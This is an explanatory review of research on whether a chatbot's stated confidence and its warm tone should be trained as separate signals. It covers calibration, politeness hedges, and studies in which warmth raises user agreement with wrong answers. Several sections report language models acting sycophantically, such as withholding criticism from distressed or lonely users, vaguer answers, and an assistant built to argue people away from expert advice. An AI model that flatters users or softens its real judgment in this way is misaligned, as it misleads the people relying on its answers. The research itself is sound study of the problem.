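# Should an AI's Expressed Confidence and Expressed Warmth Be Trained as Separate Signals?

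## What expressed confidence and warmth are, and what separating them could mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The wording of a chatbot's answer usually suggests how likely the answer is to be right, and the tone suggests how friendly its source is. Developers can adjust both. Linguists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have asked whether the two interfere with each other, either because readers believe a friendly answer more readily or because a model that learns to be friendly becomes less accurate or changes how it expresses doubt. This question bears on whether developers should train the two separately, together, or differently for different uses.

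Suppose someone writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot when the Sydney Opera House opened. Here are four replies with the same (correct) year.

| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "It opened in 1973. I am about 60% sure." | "It opened in 1973. I am about 95% sure." |
| Warm | "What a fun question for a quiz! It opened in 1973. I am about 60% sure. Hope the night goes brilliantly!" | "What a fun question for a quiz! It opened in 1973. I am about 95% sure. Hope the night goes brilliantly!" |

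The quiz writer should use the number to decide how much to check. If the 60% is accurate, about four in ten such answers are wrong, and the year is worth looking up. At 95%, about one in twenty are wrong, which may be good enough for a pub quiz. The good wishes carry no information about 1973, so a reader who gives the neutral 60% reply a 60% chance of being right should normally give the warm one the same chance. Whether readers do this is an empirical question, and the quiz writer may well remember the year and a helpful source from the warm 60% reply but forget the number.

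### Expressed confidence and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure a model appears to be from what it writes. A model can express it as a number, which machine-learning papers call verbalized confidence, or through its wording. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think" weaken a claim, and boosters such as "definitely" strengthen it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write a model's response as a reasoning trace *r*, an answer *a* and a number *c* between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the probability that *a* is correct. A model can also give a number before it answers, estimating how often it would get the question right. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, discusses this version.

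A model generates *c* as text, like the rest of its reply, rather than reading it off an internal gauge. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". That claim is too strong if applied to every model, since further training can tie the number to a record of right and wrong answers. But the words "95% sure" don't by themselves show that a model has had this training.

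Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. Take 100 answers that a model gives at 70%. If about 70 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. In symbols, let *C* be the stated confidence and let *Z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Perfect calibration then means

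Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*

for every value *c* that the model uses. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out what hangs on this for users: it makes sense to rely on a stated confidence only if the confidence indicates accuracy.

Two measures of the mismatch are common. Overconfidence, as Michael and colleagues define it, is average confidence minus average accuracy, so too much confidence on some answers can cancel too little on others. Expected calibration error avoids this cancelling. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers when answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, with larger bins counting for more. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 50 right, and gives another 100 at 90% and gets 90 right. The gaps are 20 and 0 points, so the expected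 calibration error is 10 points.

A calibrated model can still be of little use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it is right 70% of the time and says "70%" each time, its calibration error is zero, but the reader can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination, and researchers measure it separately from calibration.

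Averages can hide a difference between tones in much the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the 100 answers at 70% are warm and half neutral, and that 30 of the 50 warm ones are right against 40 of the 50 neutral ones. The total is 70, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Yet a warm "70%" from this model is worth 60%, and a neutral "70%" is worth 80%. A reader who knew this would be right to discount the friendly replies, and the rule that good wishes carry no information would fail. For the purpose of comparing tones, then, the demand has to be stricter: with *W* for the tone,

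Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*, *W* = *w*) = *c*

for warm and neutral text alike.

### Warmth, sycophancy and reliance

Warmth is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendliness and good intent. Texts typically convey it through expressions of empathy, "we" in place of "you", informal phrasing and remarks that validate the reader's feelings. This definition follows *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), except that the paper also lists trustworthiness among the things that warmth signals. The definition here omits trustworthiness so that it doesn't presuppose an answer to whether a warm text makes readers trust its facts more.

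People easily confuse warmth with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of what the model would otherwise judge true. If the quiz writer adds "I think it was 1975" and a model that would have said 1973 now says 1975, that is sycophancy, even if the reply is a curt "Correct, 1975." The reply "Easy one to mix up! It was 1973" is warm but keeps the model's original answer. Ibrahim and colleagues use a narrower definition that suits measurement, counting output as sycophantic if it affirms a user's stated belief whether or not the belief is correct.

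Perceived competence is how capable and knowledgeable readers judge the speaker to be. Reliance is acting on the speaker's answer, as the quiz writer does by printing the chatbot's answer, 1973, on the answer sheet. Overreliance is acting on an answer that is wrong. Someone can report high trust on a questionnaire and then look everything up, so ratings and reliance also need to be measured separately.

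### Judging intent, then ability

The pairing of warmth with competence comes from social psychology. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), a person who meets a stranger has to work out whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention. Warmth covers traits related to intent (friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality), and competence covers traits related to ability (intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy). The theory, called the stereotype content model, is meant to explain stereotypes of social groups, many of which are mixed. According to the model, people tend to see the old as warm but not very capable, and pity them, and to see the rich as capable but cold, and envy them.

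On its own, the model does not predict whether warmth makes a chatbot seem more or less competent, because it doesn't settle whether a chatbot is judged more like an individual or a member of a group. Fiske and colleagues write that impressions of warmth and competence tend to rise together when people judge individuals, a pattern called the halo effect, but that groups seen as higher on one are often seen as lower on the other. A friendly chatbot could therefore gain credibility as a likeable individual, or lose it by fitting a stereotype of assistants as sweet but not very bright.

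According to the same review, people treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of a person's character, because almost anyone can put it on when it is useful. They give competent behaviour more weight, because they assume that nobody can produce it at will. The first judgement also applies to chatbots, since a single line of instructions can make one friendly. The second applies poorly, because a person usually needs some expertise to sound like an expert, whereas a language model can write a fluent and assured paragraph that is wrong.

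### Why confidence is not competence

Expressed confidence is a feature of the text, accuracy depends on the facts, and perceived competence is the reader's judgment. Each can change without the others, but writers often cite a study that varied one as evidence about another. The standard measures make this mistake easy. In an early test of the stereotype content model, *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues had participants rate social groups on a competence scale with five items: competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent. A speaker who merely sounds surer will score as more competent on a scale like that, partly because "confident" is one of the items.

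In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) further divide competence into ability (capable, intelligent) and assertiveness (ambitious, self-confident), arguing that reaching a goal takes both skill and drive and that having one implies little about the other. They also divide warmth into warmth proper (friendly, empathetic) and morality (honest, fair). These distinctions help separate a confident tone from real ability, and allow for a flatterer who is warm without being honest.

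Experiments with chatbots keep the older groupings of traits. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had people converse with a chatbot at three levels of warmth and three of competence. Their instructions to the chatbot associate competence with "intelligence, efficiency, skillfulness, and confidence", and warmth with friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity. A chatbot told to be more competent may therefore give better answers, sound surer of them, or both. The trust question put to participants ("To what extent do you trust this AI?") doesn't specify whether they should judge the chatbot's intentions or its accuracy. The design is reasonable for studying general impressions of chatbots, but it cannot isolate expressed confidence and should not be cited as if it did.

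### How developers change tone and confidence

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model on example answers, which it learns to imitate. Examples in a friendly style make the model friendlier, and examples with well-chosen confidence numbers can make it better calibrated.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores often come from a second model, called a reward model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this model learns from human rankings of outputs to predict what people prefer. Each ranking combines all of a reply's qualities into one judgment, so a rater who puts the warm reply first need not say whether they preferred it for its warmth or its accuracy.

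A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It changes the model's behaviour without training. The instructions that Kadambi and colleagues wrote for their chatbot also changed its behaviour this way.

### Four places where separation could happen

"Separate" can describe the training objective, the model's internal representations, the text, or the reader's mind. Arguments about separate training often slide between these.

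In the training objective, separation means giving warmth and confidence their own scores. Wang and colleagues describe rewards that do this for correctness and confidence, with one term that rewards right answers and a scoring rule that rewards honestly reported probabilities. Some of the methods they describe train correctness and confidence at the same time, while another first trains the model to answer well, then freezes that part and tunes only the confidence. A developer could in principle add warmth either way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, which can be compatible with separation because a joint reward can be the sum of two distinct scores.

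If the separate terms are added together, however, the model can still trade accuracy for warmth. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus λ times warmth, where λ is the weight the developer puts on warmth. A right but blunt answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth gets a total of 1 + 0.2λ. A wrong but charming answer that scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for warmth gets λ. When λ exceeds 1.25, the wrong answer scores higher. Separate terms do let the developer see and set the exchange rate between accuracy and warmth, which a single preference score does not.

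Warmth and confidence could be separate in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers look for directions in these numbers that correspond to traits. Adding such a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations makes the trait stronger in the output. Warmth and confidence would be separate in this sense if adding the warmth vector did not change the model's confidence. However, a model may have an internal estimate of whether it is right that differs from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this possibility in a method that reads the internal estimate and steers the stated number towards it. Warmth could therefore be separate from the internal estimate but not from the stated confidence, if adding the warmth vector left the estimate unchanged but raised a stated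 60% to 80%.

Confidence and warmth are separate in the text if an editor could delete the friendly phrases without changing the claim or its confidence. All four Opera House replies pass this test. "I'm afraid it may have been 1973, if that helps" does worse, because "I'm afraid" and "may" could express courtesy, doubt or both. Ibrahim and colleagues aimed for this kind of separation in their training data by instructing a model to rewrite existing chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving meaning and factual accuracy. This controls what the examples contain, but not what a second model learns from them. A model that learns to imitate warm and accurate replies to old questions may still be inaccurate on a new question where the warm answer and the true answer differ.

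Readers may still mix the two signals. Leakage is a change in how reliable a reader judges a reply to be, caused by warmth alone, with content and stated confidence held fixed. If both replies state 60% confidence, but the quiz writer gives the neutral one a 60% chance of being right and the warm one a 72% chance, the leakage is 12 percentage points. The two signals are fully separate in the text, and may be in the model too. Changing the model's internals would reduce the leakage only if it also changed the words or how the app presents them.

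Training for warmth can also distort the confidence number itself, even if readers ignore the warmth. Suppose an app shows the model's confidence in a box beside the chat, and a reader judges the answer only by that number, so the chat's warmth doesn't leak into their judgment. If training for warmth has raised the number from 60% to 80% while accuracy stayed at 60%, the reader will still trust the answer too much.

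## How the same words can show both doubt and tact

The "may" in "I'm afraid it may have been 1973" could express doubt or courtesy. English has no separate vocabulary for the two, so people use "may", "perhaps" and "possibly" for both, and language models learn this usage from them. Anyone who wants to train confidence and warmth separately has to decide whether a hedge expresses doubt or courtesy, and often can't tell from the words alone.

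### Face, and why people soften what they know

The usual explanation for gentle hedges comes from politeness theory, which Brown and Levinson (1987) set out in *Politeness*. They first published the core of it in *Universals in language usage* (1978), after studying three unrelated languages whose speakers build polite sentences in very similar ways.

According to the theory, everyone tries to maintain a public self-image, or face. As Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) summarise it in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Telling someone "You have made a big mistake" threatens their positive face, while telling them "You will have to drive me to the airport" threatens their negative face.

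People often have to say such things anyway, so they try to limit the damage. They can be friendly, by giving a compliment or showing interest (positive politeness), or less direct, by apologising or hedging (negative politeness). Someone who says "I think perhaps you're wrong" may have no doubt, and may use "perhaps" only to make it easier for the other person to back down. A listener who recognises the courtesy won't take the word as an estimate of probability.

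Most of the warmth in a chatbot's text, such as empathy and validation, is closer to positive politeness than to hedging. So in principle a speaker can be kind without changing the words that express confidence.

### What listeners take "possibly" to mean

Bonnefon and Villejoubert gave 112 business students eight statements containing either "possibly" or "probably". Half the statements were neutral, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and half threatened the listener's face. The students rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% fitted what the speaker might have in mind. The best-fitting probability for "possibly" averaged 58% in neutral statements and 70% in threatening ones. For "probably", the averages were 67% and 80%. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was flawed because every threatening statement was about "you" or "your", and none of the neutral ones were.

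In a second experiment, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, kept the sentence the same and changed only the illness. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying "you will possibly suffer from insomnia soon", and to imagine the same about deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4%, so one was not simply the more common. Participants rated the probabilities as before, then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of doubt or to break the news tactfully. (The sample leaves out 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news.)

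| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took "possibly" as tact | 17.4% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability among those who heard doubt | 57% | 55% |
| Best-fitting probability among those who heard tact | 71% | 74% |
| Best-fitting probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |

The bottom row shows what psychologists already knew as the severity bias, in which people read a higher probability into the same word when the illness is worse. The other rows suggest that deafness gets the higher average mainly because more people hear "possibly" as tact. People who heard doubt took the word to mean about 56%, while those who heard tact took it to mean a little over 70%. If 60% of participants had heard tact about insomnia too, and the probabilities for each reading had stayed the same, the insomnia average would have been about 65%. The 295 people who heard doubt both times did not show the bias,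 averaging 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

However, the study didn't assign participants to hear tact or doubt, and it asked about the doctor's motive last. Someone who had just given deafness a high number might have picked "tactful" to explain that number. This is less of a worry because Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, cite later work in which the order of the two questions made no difference.

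A doctor who says "possibly" may really be unsure. Going by these averages, if the patient takes the word as tact, their estimate will be 14 to 19 points too high. Users could misread a chatbot's honest hedges about a lump or a lawsuit in the same way if they think it is being tactful, though only experiments on chatbots can show how far users trust those hedges.

### What speakers mean by it

Sirota and Juanchich tested whether speakers do what listeners suspect. They asked 132 Americans to imagine one friend who has just bought a used car and wants to know if it will break down, and another who has put all his savings into stocks. In both cases, they told participants to assume a 50% chance of bad news. Participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. In 41.6% of cases, the reason was either tact or caution about being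 wrong. Participants later assigned their own probability to each phrase, which let the researchers work out what probability each person had conveyed.

Speakers who meant only to inform conveyed a probability of 57% on average. Tactful speakers conveyed about 7 points less, and cautious ones about 12 points less. The tactful group's average was therefore closest to the 50% they were meant to convey, but few of them chose an accurate phrase. In the car story, 20% of the tactful speakers picked the phrase for an even chance, compared with 48% of the informative ones. About half of the tactful speakers chose a phrase that was too low, and more than a quarter chose one that was too high. The tactful speakers' phrases were a worse guide to what they believed, only partly because the phrases were lower.

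Studies that ask participants to choose from a list of probability phrases may exaggerate the problem, because participants have no other way to be kind. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (Clelland and Haigh, 2023), about 200 people wrote a letter in the role of a medical specialist, giving a certain or uncertain diagnosis to either a patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges than letters to doctors. When a second group rated the letters, the extra courtesy did not change how they interpreted them. This is encouraging for separating the two signals, because the writers were gentle without changing the probability they expressed.

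Clelland and Haigh describe an earlier experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) with less clear results. People who had to tell a friend that drinking was behind their failing grades also used few explicit hedges, but they became more roundabout, and readers took the more roundabout messages to be less certain. So readers sometimes mistake tact for doubt.

### A speaker who weighs truth against kindness

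Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this conflict into a mathematical model. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how it was. In her opinion it deserves between zero and three hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, which makes eight phrases. Each phrase *w* has a total utility for her:

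*U*(*w*) = *a* · ln Pr(*s* | *w*) + *b* · E(*V* | *w*) + *d* · ln Pr(*φ* | *w*) − cost(*w*)

The first term is larger the more likely Bob is to guess Ann's real opinion, *s*, from the phrase. The second term is the average number of hearts Bob will infer, assuming that more hearts make him happier. The third term is about Ann's own image, and *φ* is the mix of honesty and kindness she wants Bob to see in her. Other things being equal, longer phrases have slightly lower utility. The weights *a*, *b* and *d* are how much Ann cares about informing, being kind and looking good. She chooses phrases with higher utility more often.

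The first two terms are enough to show how a phrase can change while the belief stays the same. Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves one heart, considers only three phrases and always picks the one with the highest utility. She divides all the weight between informing and kindness. The figures for Bob's reactions are invented.

| Phrase | Chance that Bob infers one heart | Average hearts he infers | Utility, 90% weight on informing | Utility, 50% | Utility, 20% |
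|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 60% | 0.8 | **−0.38** | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 35% | 1.8 | −0.76 | **0.38** | 1.23 |
| "It was amazing" | 5% | 2.75 | −2.42 | −0.12 | **1.60** |

With equal weights, for example, "It wasn't terrible" scores 0.5 × ln 0.35 + 0.5 × 1.8, which is 0.38. Ann's opinion is one heart in every column, but her reply depends on her goals. She calls the poem bad when informing matters most to her, says it wasn't terrible when informing and kindness count equally, and calls it amazing when kindness matters most. Her reply changes when the weight on informing falls below about 65%, and again when it falls below about 33%.

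Bob has the reverse problem of working out the critic's opinion from the phrase. Suppose a blunter critic puts 90% of the weight on informing and thinks the poem deserves two hearts. If the chances that Bob infers two hearts from the three phrases are 10%, 35% and 15%, this critic's best choice is also "It wasn't terrible". Bob can't tell from the phrase whether the critic thinks the poem deserves two hearts and is being frank, or thinks it deserves one and is being gentle. The listener in the model therefore has to infer the speaker's opinion and motives together.

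Yoon and colleagues tested the model by asking 202 people to choose what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When she had both aims and the poem was bad, people favoured phrases like "It wasn't terrible", even for a poem with no hearts, where the phrase is literally false. Such phrases let Ann show that she wants to be both honest and kind, even though she can't be both about a dreadful poem. Only the version of the model with all three terms reproduced this preference. The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices and a version without the kindness term explained 96%, but a comparison that penalises extra flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000.

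In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) point out that models like this one mostly explain choices among a few fixed phrases, while people in conversation have many ways to be polite. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* stresses that some politeness is also convention. A person can say "perhaps" out of habit, and a language model trained on that person's writing could pick up the habit.

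### The same weights in chatbots

Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from this line of research, according to Zhao's thesis of the same title. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights by giving models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI situations like Bob's, with the opinion on a scale of one to five stars, and working back from the phrases each model chose.

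Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights more sharply than they shift people's. In all three model families, an instruction to make someone feel good, rather than inform them, lowered the weight on informing and raised the weight on appearances. The weight on the listener's actual feelings was also low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this combination as a signature of sycophancy, in which the speaker looks kind but tells the listener little and does little for them. They haven't yet tried the measure on models trained to be sycophantic, so the label is tentative. By default, reasoning before answering made models come across as more informative, but under the feel-good instruction even a small amount of reasoning strengthened the sycophantic pattern.

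Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models through training on preference rankings. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informing than data that emphasised harmlessness and helpfulness, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of data. Training on general preferences therefore changes these weights even if the developer doesn't measure them.

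The method works because the prompt states what the speaker thinks. When that belief is fixed at one star, the choice of phrase shows how much weight the speaker gives to tact, but ordinary chatbot conversations don't include a statement of what the chatbot believes.

### The same post, with and without its author in the room

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the model's own judgment of a post attributed to a third party as a substitute for the label. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first commented on each post as the work of an unnamed third party. The researchers worded this instruction five ways and counted the majority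 verdict as the model's independent judgment. Each model then received the post alone, as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the position each reply took, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 140.

On the conflict posts, models dropped between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their critical judgments about a stranger when they addressed the person directly. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it was describing a stranger, but told the juror only that jurors should be impartial. Shifts from lenient to harsh were much rarer (4.0% for Llama, none for Claude), so random variation between replies can't explain the pattern.

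Part of the gap may still come from how the prompts were worded and how the replies were scored. The first prompt asked for comments on the narrator's actions, while the second made no request. Claude found fault in 94% of the posts under the first prompt, so asking for comments may partly invite criticism. Replies that gave no verdict were also counted as lenient. It is fair to say that these judgments were "withheld", but some of the models may have been answering a different question rather than sparing anyone's feelings.

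The second half of the study avoids this problem by comparing replies to the same user message with and without a note about the user's mood. Li and colleagues tried seven moods, usually in the system prompt ("The user has been feeling sad lately"). Mentioning loneliness raised the share of critical judgments missing from the replies by 12.9 percentage points on average, and mentioning distress raised it by 10.3. Even joy raised it by 7.8, so mentioning any feeling seems to make models more lenient. Claude changed little when the mood was in the system prompt, but its rate rose by 16 points when users had said earlier in the conversation that they were distressed.

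On the unpopular opinions, models became vague and rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63.2 points. Some replies discussed the least contentious part of a post, and others turned to the user's feelings. Li and colleagues suggest that developers separate empathic tone from evaluative stance during training, but they didn't test this.

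### What a count of hedges can show

Li and colleagues also counted hedges and boosters per sentence in the replies to the unpopular opinions. They tested seven models with seven moods, and hedges rose significantly in 35 of the 49 combinations compared with the version that mentioned no mood. Hedges were most frequent for users who were sad, lonely or distressed. Models also used more hedges and fewer boosters when they disagreed with the user, wholly or in part, than when they agreed.

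Models used more hedges, such as "perhaps", but they also used significantly more boosters, such as "absolutely", in 42 of the 49 comparisons. Li and colleagues describe the differences between moods and the baseline as modest. If hedges and boosters both reflected one underlying level of confidence, one should rise as the other falls. The rise in both looks more like a shift to an emotional manner than a sign that models become less sure of themselves when they talk to sad people. A measure of strong emotional reactions rose in all 49 comparisons.

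Replies contained more hedges when users mentioned being lonely. Loneliness is hardly evidence about whether a user's opinion is right, so something other than the evidence caused the increase. Some of the increase probably came from the growing share of replies that took no position, which were also heavily hedged. Whatever the cause, a user who reads each "perhaps" as doubt will be misled more often after mentioning loneliness.

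The counts can't show whether the model's own estimate changed. Hedges would rise in the same way if the model had become less sure, or if it had stayed just as sure and become more polite. The counts also can't show whether the hedged replies were wrong more often, because an unpopular opinion usually has no answer key. Word lists also miss a good deal. One way models avoided giving an opinion of a user's argument was to write "Online discussions can become heated," which contains nothing that most people would call a hedge.

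### How a model's phrases differ from people's

Where questions do have right answers, researchers can check how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, began with a table of what people mean by 115 such phrases, which they compiled from psychology experiments with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had language models answer questions using phrases of this kind, and fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted as well as possible which answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were:

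| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The right-hand column is better understood as a track record for each phrase, although Duan and colleagues write as if GPT-4o assigns these probabilities to the phrases. The values come from whether the answers were correct, and nobody asked GPT-4o what it took "very likely" to mean. Every GPT-4o value in the comparison is a whole number of thirty-firsts (0.355 is 11/31 and 0.677 is 21/31), which looks more like a rescaled ranking than a set of measured frequencies. If so, the zero for "likely" would mean that the phrase had the worst record, not that every such answer was wrong. The order is probably more reliable than the numbers, but it is strange, because GPT-4o's "I think"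 was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", while people rank "very likely" higher.

Using only the human table, Duan and colleagues could tell right answers from wrong ones by their phrasing better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one there, the right answer had the more confident phrase only 41% of the time, while chance would be 50%. Refitting the values to GPT-4o's own record raised this to about 60%. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others, so part of the mismatch with people is common to the models.

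Science questions carry little risk of embarrassment, so tact can explain little of this mismatch. With bad news or criticism, readers would not know how often claims worded that way are correct, and they also could not tell whether the phrase was there for politeness. Developers can train a model to use phrases as readers understand them, but given what Li and colleagues found, they would need to check that this still holds when the user says they are lonely.

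## Experiments on whether a warm tone changes how far people trust an answer

A chatbot's friendly tone could mislead people by making the same claim seem more likely to be true, even if they don't misread its words (by mistaking doubt for tact, for example). Researchers can test for this by keeping the claim fixed, varying the tone, and checking how far people believe the claim or act on it.

Before chatbots were common, Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, gave people a computer aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated engine. One version of the aid was patient and the other kept interrupting. People trusted the patient aid more and did better with it, and its good manners made up for much of the harm when its advice was less reliable. But good manners here meant not interrupting, which could improve people's work even if it didn't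 make them like the aid more.

Friendliness itself could also change how capable a chatbot seems. It could make the chatbot seem more capable, which is called the halo effect, or less capable when people compare two chatbots, which is called a compensation effect.

### A cheerful chatbot and six hard questions

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many websites credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, but didn't know that the researchers had arranged this. They could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another AI, and a browser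 extension recorded the pages they opened.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the content the same, they had a model rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, both when its answer was wrong (a log-odds increase of 0.72, p = .030) and when it was right (0.66, p = .057). The odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, and log-odds are their natural logarithm.

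Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result passes the usual threshold of p < .05. But the two estimates, 0.72 and 0.66, are nearly the same, and each has a standard error of about a third. That one p-value is just below the threshold and the other just above it is no evidence that the effects differ. The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree with the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong.

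Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers suggest that a warm tone makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict, without their noticing. Their evidence that people don't notice is that only seven mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. This evidence is weak, because someone can notice a tone and not think to write about it.

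The statistical model also controlled for each person's general trust in chatbots, their confidence in their own answer and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after reading the chatbot's answers, so if the tone changed the ratings, the model would misstate tone's total effect. People were much less likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived difficulty lowered the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 1.87, a much larger effect than that of tone.

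### Trusting everything more, or telling right from wrong less well

A warm tone could make readers more likely to accept any answer, or it could make it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the log-odds of accepting right answers and the log-odds of accepting wrong ones measures how well readers tell them apart. If warmth raises both log-odds by the same amount, the gap stays the same.

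The published estimates allow a rough calculation. With the neutral chatbot, the model's log-odds of agreement are 1.11 for a right answer and −0.60 for a wrong one, for a typical participant and question. Log-odds of *x* convert to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

so −0.60 becomes 35%. Adding 0.72 for warmth gives 0.12, which is 53%.

| | Agreement when the chatbot is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Gap in log-odds |
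|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% (1.11) | 35% (−0.60) | 1.71 |
| Warm | 85% (1.77) | 53% (0.12) | 1.65 |

These percentages are illustrative. The starting values are uncertain, and the increases would be smaller if averaged over all participants, because some people accept or reject nearly every answer regardless of tone.

The gap in log-odds hardly changes, which suggests that people lowered their standards for all answers and didn't become worse judges. However, the change in the gap has a margin of error of almost 1 in either direction, so warmth may have made their judgment worse too. In percentage points, the gap narrows from 40 to 32, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability further when it is close to 50% than when it is already high. A researcher who compared only percentages could therefore report that warmth made people less discerning.

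Accepting more answers is useful if most of them are right. Suppose the questions were true-or-false, so that anyone who rejected a wrong answer would end up with the right one. With the agreement rates above, users would do as follows:

| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Users' accuracy, neutral chatbot | Users' accuracy, warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 66% |
| 75% | 73% | 76% |
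| 90% | 74% | 82% |

Warmth helps when the chatbot is right more than about 63% of the time and does harm when it is right less often. It can help because users of the neutral version reject a quarter of the chatbot's right answers. A chatbot that is reliable on recipes and unreliable on case law will probably be equally warm about both, so users will agree more often with its answers on both. A well-calibrated statement of confidence could raise agreement on the recipes alone.

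The warm chatbot led people to accept more of its mistakes, but the experiment didn't show that they got more questions wrong. This is partly because the actual questions had four options, and many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. By the same conversion, when the chatbot was wrong, the typical participant found the right answer only about 15% of the time with the neutral chatbot and about 12% with the warm one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .347). Across all six questions, the estimated effect of warmth on accuracy was slightly positive, but also not significant.

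### A friendly assistant that argues with experts

The same three researchers got a different result when they asked people to make a decision with no right answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

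All participants heard the same arguments. For half, the assistant was warm, with greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. Independently of this, half heard the arguments explained through their own work, studies or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion by how much people's confidence in the experts fell, and reliance by whether people changed their decision.

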